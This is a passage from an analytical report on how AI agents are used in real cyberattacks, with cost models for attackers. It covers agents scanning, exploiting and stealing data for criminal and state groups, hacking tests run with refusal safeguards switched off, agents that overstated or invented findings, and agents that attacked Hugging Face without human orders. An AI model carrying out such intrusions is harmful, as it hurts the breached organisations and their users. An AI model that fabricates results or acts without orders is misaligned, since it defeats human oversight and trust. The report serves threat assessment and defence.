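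UK AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are more relevant to an attacker with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Users can often remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. UK AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

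### Agents and professionals on a real network

Tests on ranges don't include human competitors. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) directly compares ten professionals with several AI agents on a university's computer science networks. In penetration testing, an organisation lets people attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. These networks had about 8,000 machines that staff and students depended on. Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

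The researchers tested six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours to match the human testers. They scored each weakness by its severity and the technical skill needed to find and exploit it, with a small penalty for weaknesses that a tester confirmed but did not exploit.

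The better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional on 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. It reported 11 weaknesses, 9 of them real. The other version also reported 11, but only 6 were real, and it still outscored half of the professionals. The professionals made far fewer false reports, and eight of the ten made none. A false report wastes a client's time in an authorised test, and an attacker who acts on one wastes effort and, on a watched network, runs another risk of getting caught. The agents also struggled with programs that require clicking through a graphical interface.

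Certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester. The lower price may not apply to the version that placed second. The hourly rate is also a poor guide to what an attacker pays for a successful intrusion, which depends on how many hours and failed attempts it takes.

The existing agents did much worse. Two refused the task and one stalled at the start, so all three found nothing. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, beat only two of the ten professionals and stopped after less than 20 minutes. GPT-5 in CyAgent, a research tool, scored lower than all ten. Yet on Cybench, a standard set of short hacking challenges, GPT-5 had scored about the same in CyAgent (45.9%) as in ARTEMIS (48.6%). Challenge scores alone would not have shown that the software around the model made a large difference on a big, messy network, where an agent has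 to keep track of its work for hours.

All of these agents ran models from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at working for long periods. Most of the agents at the university stopped within two hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for more than 15 hours and reached the goal every time. The software around the model still matters. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in Booz Allen's test, but The Next Web reports that pairing it with a cheap piece of software was enough to change the ranking. A model can therefore score low because the testers used it badly.

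The 2025 study probably understates how well current agents would rank against professionals. It is harder to say how much agents' accuracy has improved. UK AISI counts a range run as a success if the agent eventually gets control, however many false leads it followed, so its success rates can't replace the accuracy rates of 82% and 55% that Lin and colleagues measured.

### Tests with and without defenders

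None of these tests included a security team trying to remove the agent. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and agents were not penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated what it detected. Unlike the ranges, the university's networks were live and had real users, as well as ordinary defences. A member of the IT department watched the logs for problems caused by the study, and a researcher watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

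The tests measured how often agents succeed when d in the earlier formula, the chance that a failure ends the operation, is close to zero. An agent that succeeds every time under those conditions might have a few conspicuous failures along the way or hundreds. Its success rate would be the same, but an agent with hundreds would be much easier to catch. GPT-6.2 Astra's experiments on the hardened systems are the kind of live search that Heelan expected to be risky, and a security team would have 15 hours to notice them. Thesis9 reports UK AISI's view that the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage.

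Some researchers have tested attacking agents against AI defenders that respond during the attack. The results differed sharply between simulated networks, so they don't give a general success rate for defended networks. UK AISI is adding active defences to its own ranges. Real intrusions by criminals and states also provide evidence, since some of their victims actively defend themselves.

The tests may also understate what an attacker could achieve. UK AISI calls its Zero Energy result a floor, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might all improve it. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can also accept getting caught at most of those they try. The lack of a security team on the ranges is realistic for some organisations. At a company with 50 employees and nobody reading the alerts, an intruder faces conditions much closer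 to those in the tests, probably with weaker protection than Zero Energy had.

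## How much human work remains in real attacks

Tests show what agents can do when nobody is trying to stop them. In real intrusions, the records attackers leave behind sometimes show which parts of the work people still did. Few published cases include all the details an analyst would want in order to tell whether agents helped the attackers or replaced them: how many people took part, how skilled they were, how many targets they had, what the agents did and when a person stepped in.

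### How GTG-1002 divided the work

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

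The operators gave a target to software they had built around Claude Code, and the software split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scouting to exploitation, approved the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on what data to take.

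Anthropic reports that getting from a first scan to a foothold took Claude one to four hours and the human operator 2 to 10 minutes. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator contributed 4 or 5% of the total time in these two parts of the work. If a skilled person would have needed as long as Claude did, then by the formula for partial automation, each operator could run 20 to 25 times as many operations.

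Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign implies a smaller gain of 5 to 10 times. The difference may come from human work outside the two examples, such as choosing targets. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions met their goals. The estimate presumably leaves out those teams' labour.

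People also had to check Claude's findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The best agent in Lin and colleagues' university test also made false reports. Anthropic doesn't say how much time GTG-1002 spent on checking, so it is hard to know how much this reduced the gain from using Claude.

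Anthropic gives no headcount either, but it describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. Its members were skilled enough to build the software that ran the agents, although they mostly connected existing open-source tools. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can let skilled people do much more, but weaker evidence that unskilled people could have run the same campaign.

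### Objections to the report

Some security researchers doubted the report because they could check so little of it. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other analysts look for the same intruder. It said it based the 80 to 90% figure on the pace of activity and the volume of requests, but did not show the calculation. Readers had to trust a company that sells the model and recommends it for cyber defence.

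Later cases have largely answered this objection for AI-run intrusions in general. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists attackers' network addresses, domains and malware names. It also matches one group's methods to activity that Microsoft had described separately in July. Outsiders have since recovered agents' logs without help from an AI company. Reuters read some of these logs and independently identified six victims, in a story carried by Claims Journal. None of this confirms the figures for GTG-1002, for which Anthropic is still the only source.

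The other common objection was that little in the campaign was new. GTG-1002 relied on standard tools and familiar methods, so ordinary defences should have worked against it. Much of the later evidence supports this. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying in November 2026 that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique.

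However, attackers have used AI to find new flaws, even if they exploit them in familiar ways. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 found several unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. A lone hacktivist, GTG-50029, developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it successfully on at least four sites. In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had seen, for the first time, an attacker with an exploit it believes AI helped to develop for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

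Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). This is what one would expect if exploit development had become easier, but the count doesn't show how many of the exploits involved AI, and investigators may also have become better at spotting zero-days.

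The objection that these attacks use no new methods matters less for a threat estimate than it first appears. Old methods work on a company that relied on attackers being scarce, if someone tries them. In The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security firm TrendAI similarly says of recent attacks on Japan that AI "has increased the attackers' workforce" while the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors. Agents can check thousands of possible entry points at once.

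### A gang that worked faster

The ransomware gang Aur0ra, which began claiming victims in 2026, is a well-documented case of AI helping people who could already carry out attacks. Between 8 April and 21 May, one or more of its Russian-speaking hackers held 28 chat sessions with a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent in Cursor, a programming tool. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) reports 10 target organisations, and Reuters reported break-ins at at least seven companies.

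The hackers gave the agent credentials or an existing route into these targets, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026). They then typed short instructions, and the agent scanned internal networks, looked for accounts with more access and attempted exploits. Many of its commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked.

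Eyal Sela directs threat intelligence at Gambit Security, the Israeli firm that found the logs. He told Reuters that the agent probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" by sparing them manual work. That corresponds to a u of 0.3 to 0.5 in the uplift formula if the hackers used the time they saved to attack more victims. His estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, and Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

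The security firm Sophos found agents doing considerably more for the same gang. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes records that Sophos recovered in late August. The operators gave the agents a login, a target and an objective. With little further input, the agents mapped the network, searched for passwords and moved between machines. In some networks they gained administrative control of the Windows domain, which manages the organisation's accounts and computers. The gang later named three of those victims on its leak site.

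People still broke in and launched the ransomware. They also overruled the agents on tactics, using the kind of judgement a live network requires. For example, one operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find a method less likely to be detected.

Sophos and Gambit appear to have worked from different records. The gang may have handed more work to the agents over time, or the two firms may have seen different sessions. eSecurity Planet concluded from Gambit's findings that the near-term threat is experienced criminals using agents to remove slow manual steps, not agents replacing those criminals. That description is too narrow for the middle of the attack chain, where Sophos found that agents carried out a long run of consecutive steps that would otherwise have kept a skilled operator busy, although people handled both ends.

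An attack campaign can be large even when people approve the AI agents' work. In another ransomware case with human approval, the attackers targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

### An attacker without the skills

In June 2026 the malware researchers at OALABS described a man who seems to have gained more skill than speed from his agents. He had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his working folder before cleaning up and gave it to the researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and details of breaches at 14 or more companies. He mostly used Claude Code running Opus 4.5, with some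 help from OpenAI's Codex. Both agents ran models at least one generation behind the best then available.

The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude then researched the services a company exposed, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, confirmed its access and collected data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution he appeared to lack, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

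The agent substituted for a skilled attacker even though a person took part throughout, because without it he would probably have needed a skilled partner. Nobody observed him working without AI, so we can only guess at his unaided ability. He repeatedly stole other people's installations of Claude, and used Claude in at least one of the thefts.

It is harder to tell from the logs how much time he spent. More than 1,000 sessions for 14 known breaches averages more than 70 sessions per breach, although some sessions presumably went to failed targets or other tasks. An attacker who uses an agent in place of an expert can still spend long hours at the keyboard. His case shows a fall in the skill an attack requires, but the evidence that attacks take fewer human hours comes from GTG-1002.

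The attacker was careless about hiding his identity, even with the agent's help. He asked Claude to edit a CV that gave his full name and location, and he later revealed his home internet address. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth and suggested ways to profit from it, but the logs contain no evidence that he made money.

### Campaigns that ran with little supervision

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cyber cases involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Some attackers asked Claude for help with malware, some had it carry out an intrusion while they chose each target, and some left groups of agents to attack several victims in parallel for hours or days.

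The hacktivist GTG-50029 was a single French speaker who targeted European political parties, news media and think tanks. Agents supervised other agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and vetted findings. The hacktivist breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets, which is a respectable rate for one person. Few cases have a published count of targets as well as breaches.

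A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic found that operators in this set of cases often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the agent a general goal and left it to find the valuable data.

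GTG-10007, a group whose members included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents continued searching for software flaws while the members were away, and one set of agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. But the operators joined in when the work reached a victim's internal network. This fits Heelan's expectation that agents would take over exploit development sooner than work in live systems.

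A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, automated a different task that is easy to check. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when they did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its operator mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions, but a person still chose each target.

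In these cases, people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. Several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations where a person directed every step.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google's November report on attackers' use of AI, describes an exposed server that Google's researchers found running a system they named exploit_agent. Otto explains that the system compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion.

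Comments in the code were in Russian, and the stolen data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The researchers didn't name a group or a state. A person still set up the system and gave it access to AI models, but doesn't have to repeat that work for every victim.

Google did not disclose how many organisations the system breached. Without that number and the number of failed attempts, nobody outside Google can tell whether exploit_agent was effective or just made many attempts. Its traces were noisy, and some AI-generated exploits don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of two security updates for the programming language PHP on 21 October. Most failed, and AI had probably written many of them.

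The evidence for full automation is also stronger for breaking in than for what attackers do afterward. Google's researchers found scripts on the server for exploring internal networks, guessing passwords and keeping access, but Otto's account doesn't make clear how much of that ran without a person. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case, in which agents took over a cloud resource and then planned, built and ran a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours.

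Google's claim to a first applies to attacks that somebody intended. During the summer, OpenAI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face without orders from a human attacker. METR (2026) found that 700 agents took part.

A count of human prompts would allow better comparisons between attacks than descriptions such as "80 to 90%" or "no human in the loop". *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that people typed 1,951 prompts across 260 sessions, only a few per target, in a campaign that used the attack tool Cairn.

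Older kinds of attack continue alongside more autonomous ones. TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan in 2026. On one, a platform with 44 agents ran a standard process that checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses. On another, a person led the attack and used AI to speed up planning and tool-building. The third belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three shared an operator.

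### How these cases came to light

Many of these cases are public because an attacker made a mistake. Aur0ra and the operator of exploit_agent left servers open to the internet, as did the attackers that TrendAI studied. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, has collected attackers' prompt logs because, in its words, "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". The hackers in those logs had all levels of skill, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so carelessness isn't limited to beginners. Attackers who secure their servers and delete their logs are still missing from this evidence, and they probably include some of the most capable.

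AI companies find other cases by monitoring their own customers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its investigators flagged them. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it would miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. exploit_agent used locally hosted models for part of its work. As open-weight models improve, providers may see a smaller share of attacks.

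Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts are probably closer to ordinary misuse. Among them, 67.3% used AI to build attack tools such as malware, the most common use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). People can use AI to build a tool without having an agent run an intrusion, although some accounts may have done both.

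Many of the companies that report attacks also sell protection against them, so they benefit when attacks sound frightening. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings together with the company's AI Threat Defense product, and Gambit, CloudSEK, Sophos and TrendAI are all security businesses. Their logs can still be accurate, and outsiders can check some of their claims, as Reuters did when it identified Aur0ra's victims. But the companies' commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to recovered prompts and confirmed victims than to words such as "first" and "autonomous".

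The public record undercounts attacks by careful attackers and attacks that use private models. It also probably makes agents look more independent than they usually are, because striking cases are the ones chosen for reporting. These biases don't cancel out. The record shows that agents have replaced skilled labour in some real attacks, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of attacks they run, or how often they fail, since failed attempts rarely leave anything to report.

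The table compares the main cases. "Unknown" means that the published accounts give no figure.

| Case | People | Targets | Agents' work | Human work | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unknown number; skilled and state-backed | About 30, a handful breached | Most steps from scouting to sorting stolen data | Choosing targets, approving key steps, checking results | Anthropic |
| Aur0ra, April–May logs | One or more experienced criminals | 10, at least 7 breached | Scanning networks and attempting exploits | Supplying a way in and directing the work | eSecurity Planet, Claims Journal |
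| Aur0ra, Sophos records | Unknown number | Unknown; 3 named on the leak site | Moving through networks and gaining control of accounts | Breaking in, setting objectives, launching ransomware | Markovic |
| OALABS case | 1, low-skilled | At least 14 breached, total unknown | Finding flaws, writing exploits, collecting data | Giving vague instructions and trying to profit | OALABS |
| GTG-50029 | 1 hacktivist | 42, at least 14 breached | Scouting, reviewing code, vetting findings | Choosing targets and using the stolen data | Anthropic |
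| GTG-10007 | A small team, including 2 students | About 50, at least 3 breached | Searching for flaws and gathering information unattended | Building the system and working inside networks | Anthropic |
| GTG-20006 | Unknown number; suspected state group | More than 20, several breached | Phishing, stealing data, rebuilding detected malware | Choosing each target and refining instructions | Anthropic |
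| exploit_agent | Unknown number; Russian-speaking | Unknown | Everything from studying updates to running exploits | Setting up the system | Otto |

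## What an attack costs and which targets become worth attacking

Whether cheap attacks with a low success rate make money depends on what each attempt costs and how often attempts succeed. Published accounts of intrusions rarely include both figures.

### Cost per success

Suppose an operation costs c on average and succeeds with probability p. An attacker who runs N operations spends N × c and can expect N × p successes. The average cost of each success is then

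**cost per success = c / p**

which includes the price of the failures. If G is the average gain from a success, after any expense of turning access into money, the attack pays when

**G > c / p**

An attack that costs $500 per attempt and works half the time costs $1,000 per success on average, the same as one that costs $10 per attempt and works once in a hundred times.

Quoting only the price of an attempt can make an attack look far cheaper than it is. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes 1,000 AI runs that cost under $20,000 in total and found a software flaw that reviewers and automated tests had missed for 27 years. Each run cost about $20, but if that flaw had been the only useful result, the cost per success would have been nearly $20,000.

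### The Cairn campaign

Cairn is an open-source platform on which AI agents work together towards a goal, and criminals have adopted it for break-ins. The operator enters a target and an objective. The agents post what they discover to a shared board and decide what to try next. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to. *Inside Cairn* (2026), by Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge, describes more than 20 Cairn control panels that apparent criminals had left open to the internet, which let him watch the attacks.

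The busiest operator was a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September 2026. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 of tokens, apparently from Claude Code and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That is about $4 per site tried and $50 per company breached, with a success rate of about 8%. The success rate is rough, partly because it compares companies breached with sites tried.

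The $5,000 is also uncertain, since NorForge couldn't see how many tokens the agents used. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge put the average at about $5 per project, counting failed and interrupted ones, and the success rate at about 10%. This gives $50 per success again, but both calculations rely on NorForge's guess about tokens, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure. If the agents used ten times as many tokens as NorForge thinks, each success cost $500.

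Attackers on different panels also used different criteria for success. But NorForge checked some of the sites and found tools the attackers had installed to get back in later, so at least some of the successes were real.

Success rates vary widely even with the same platform. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at 10 of them, a success rate of up to 53%, which is more than six times as high. These attackers may have chosen easier targets, spent more on each one or counted success more generously. At a 53% success rate, each success would cost about $8 if an attempt cost $4, or about $190 if an attempt cost $100.

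A price "per company" can also mean per company attacked or per company breached. The title of Sela's report on an earlier campaign that used Cairn gives $25 a company. If a campaign spends $25 on every company it attacks and breaks into 8% of them, each breach costs about $300.

### Compared with human labour

The successful intrusions typically took the agents about 23 hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional penetration tester costs $60 an hour, so 23 hours would cost $1,380. That is about 28 times the agents' $50, even though it assumes that the person never fails. The agents failed about 11 times for every success. If a person failed as often and spent 23 hours on each attempt, each success would cost 12 × $1,380, or $16,560.

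A good tester might finish sooner or give up on a hopeless site after an hour, and criminals may earn much less than $60. But a person who never failed would have to work for just over $2 an hour to match the agents' $50.

Failures also matter less to an attacker who uses agents. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, an attacker has a little over a 1% chance of failing 50 times in a row. Those 50 attempts would cost about $200 in tokens, or $69,000 in a tester's time, so people who could never have paid for that many failures can now afford to start.

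Irregular and Wiz, a cloud security firm, found an even larger difference in tests. *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026) reports that agents completed expert-level challenges for under $50 in model costs, compared with close to $100,000 for human researchers whom companies pay to find flaws. The human figure probably reflects what a serious flaw is worth to a company more than the hours needed to find it. The agents solved 9 out of 10 challenges modelled on real attacks when they had a clear target. In more realistic conditions they did worse and their costs doubled, but they still cost far less than the human researchers.

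### What the $50 leaves out

NorForge's estimate covers only tokens. The operator also had to set up Cairn, pay for servers to host 14 control panels, and build the automated process that seems to have supplied the targets. Some of the set-ups presumably failed. If these fixed costs add up to F, then

**full cost per success = c / p + F / (N × p)**

where N is the number of operations. Suppose the operator put in 100 hours of work, also worth $60 an hour. F would be $6,000, which adds $60 to each of 100 successes and brings the full cost to $110. With ten times as many targets and the same success rate, it would add only $6. The operator's time therefore matters most in small campaigns, unless larger ones need much more supervision.

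Turning access into money costs extra, and it isn't clear that this operator made any. NorForge thinks the operator aimed to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and profit from it later. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents had taken. Farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that the intruders had reached sensitive information. Home appliance maker SharkNinja said they had reached only a separate site with product support information, and a break-in like that might be worth less than the $50 it cost.

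Another Cairn user whom NorForge watched stole a large amount of credit card data. The evidence from the largest campaign, though, shows that break-ins have become cheap, but not that they were profitable.

### Why most people used to escape

Well before AI agents, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* why so many people neglect basic security and come to no harm. He pointed out that two billion internet users could not each face a determined attacker, because there were far too few attackers. Even two million attackers would have had 1,000 users each. In 2026, one person using Cairn tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks.

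Herley adds that attackers who want money have to make a profit on average:

**E{G} − C > 0**

Here E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including failures, and C is the average cost, including finding victims and turning access into money. This is the same condition as G > c / p, written per attempt instead of per success.

He then divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets, N. The total cost of a scalable attack barely rises when the attacker adds targets, so doubling their number costs much less than twice as much:

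**C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)**

Bulk phishing and computer viruses work this way. A non-scalable attack needs separate effort for every target, so its cost rises in proportion to their number:

**C(N) ∝ N**

Spear phishing is non-scalable, as is nearly any attack that requires knowing about the target. Herley considers most types of attack non-scalable, although the scalable ones are the ones everybody sees.

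His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), applies this to attackers who put effort into each victim. They reach far fewer people than a bulk attacker, so they have to get more from each one. That requires wealth to be concentrated in a few victims whom they can identify. American wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of people have more than the average. A targeted attacker does best to ignore everyone else, however careless they are.

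In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley go further and argue that many attacks which would work in particular cases lose money on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Suppose an attacker pays $12 an hour for labor and each name takes ten minutes to find, so each name costs $2. If one name in 1,000 leads to a gain of $500, the average gain is 50 cents, and the attacker loses $1.50 per name. An insecure practice can therefore survive for years even though anyone can see how to exploit it.

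### Tailored attacks at a few dollars each

If an agent could find each dog's name for 5 cents, the same scheme would make 45 cents per person. Across a million people, the attacker would make $450,000 instead of losing $1.5 million, even though the accounts would be no easier to open.

The Cairn campaign was non-scalable by Herley's definition, because the agents investigated each shop separately and attacking twice as many would have used roughly twice as many tokens. But this separate effort cost about $4 per site. The operator's own effort was much closer to scalable, since a few lines of instructions worked for many sites. Herley's formulas still describe how costs grow, but an attack that needs separate effort for every target no longer has to be expensive.

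Lower costs also make it easier to choose targets. Herley calls a target viable if an attack on it would succeed and bring in more than it costs on average. An attacker can't see which targets are viable and has to go by visible signs, such as occupation or address. If a fraction d of all targets are viable, and at least a fraction T of attacks has to pay off, the attacker needs a sign that is about

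**T / d**

times as common among viable targets as among the others. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 has to pay off, the sign has to be 500 times as common. Even medical tests rarely discriminate so well. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it.

T is the cost of an operation divided by the gain from a success, so it depends on price. The table keeps d at 1 in 10,000 and sets the gain from each success at $10,000.

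| Cost per operation | Attacks that must pay off | How many times as common the sign must be |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| $50 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| $5 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| $1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1, so the attacker can pick targets at random |

At $5 per operation, close to NorForge's estimate for Cairn, a sign much weaker than a mammogram is enough.

The Cairn operator also improved the odds by raising d. A task translated by Snorre Fagerland describes its targets as confirmed online shops with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. An automated browser had already checked that customers could place orders on them.

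*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the later, published version of Herley's paper, warns that a tenfold drop in the density of profitable targets usually reduces the number an attacker can afford to pursue by more than tenfold, because there are a tenth as many to find and the attacker can afford to pursue a smaller share of them. Cheaper attempts don't change the number of profitable targets, but they increase the share an attacker can afford to pursue.

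### The victims in between

Goldman goes too far in writing that cost no longer constrains attackers and that every exposed system is now worth testing. As Herley noted about earlier automated attacks, if an attack cost nothing, attackers would hit every target all the time.

Some targets are still worth too little to attack. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand hacked computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. That price is more than a decade old, but it would have to rise several hundredfold before anyone could profit from selling hacked home computers that cost $50 each to break into.

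The biggest change is for victims worth more than $50 to an attacker but less than the cost of a skilled person's time. Based on rough figures from the Cairn campaign, that time costs $1,380 to $16,560 per successful attack.

The scarcity of skilled attackers further raises how valuable a target can be without being attacked. An expert who could make $100,000 from a bank in a week will ignore a small company that would bring in $20,000, even though attacking it would be profitable. An attacker who can pay for the tokens can use agents to go after both. This removes much of the protection that Irregular's 50-employee software company had.

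These models cover attackers who want money. Spy agencies and hacktivists do not need a profit and can pursue any target they consider important enough to spend their budget on. A lower cost per success lets them pursue lower-priority targets as well.

### Rarely used software

The same reasoning applies to software. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a deliberately simple model of what an exploit is worth to a criminal:

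**value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

"Profit per exploit" is the profit from each affected user. The cost at the end of the formula depends only partly on a program's popularity. An attacker has to work out how the program functions whether it has a thousand users or a million, which helps explain why, as Ptacek observed, the best people work on Chrome.

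Suppose an attacker earns $1 from each affected user. If a program has 10 million users and an exploit for it costs $500,000, the attacker's profit is $9.5 million. A program with 10,000 users has a thousandth of the users, but its exploit won't be a thousand times cheaper. If that exploit costs $20,000, the attacker loses $10,000. If agents can build it for $200, the attacker's profit is $9,800, and at that cost any program with more than 200 users becomes worth attacking.

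Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could do such work by downloading 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They gave the source code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to look for flaws. The model reported flaws in 54 of the extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19, 3 of them high-severity. The model cost $270 to run, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per high-severity one.

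Carlini and colleagues still considered this too expensive for criminals. The $270 leaves out human work. The model couldn't yet build and test exploits, so the researchers checked all 54 flaws by hand. If each check took an hour at $60, the checks would have added $3,240, or 12 times the model's cost. The researchers expected this expense to nearly disappear once models could do the checking, and agents have since become good at testing exploits.

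Small programs also tend to stay vulnerable for longer. The researchers reported the flaws to the extensions' developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem. Another developer had let a web domain lapse, and anyone who bought it could have attacked the extension's users.

Attackers have begun using agents against specialised software. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cairn's agents failed to break in for a day, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application.

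The smallest case is software that only one organisation uses, such as a website built for a single shop. The attacker then has to recover the whole cost of finding a flaw from that one victim. When finding it took an expert several weeks, only a rich victim could yield enough to cover that cost. There may also be more of this software now. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Goldman that people in marketing and design are building their own applications with AI, connecting them to sensitive data and putting them on the public internet without knowing anything about security.

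Carlini and colleagues focused on obscure programs partly because the models of early 2025 were not good at finding new flaws in popular ones. Models have since improved at this, as GPT-6 Astra's database exploit showed. Agents now make obscure programs worth attacking, and popular programs are no safer as a result.

### Searching through stolen data

An attacker can also increase the profit from each victim, the other part of Carlini and colleagues' formula. Ransomware attackers extort everyone in the same way, by locking their files, although many people have something on their computers that they would pay more to keep private. Finding it used to require a person to read through each victim's files.

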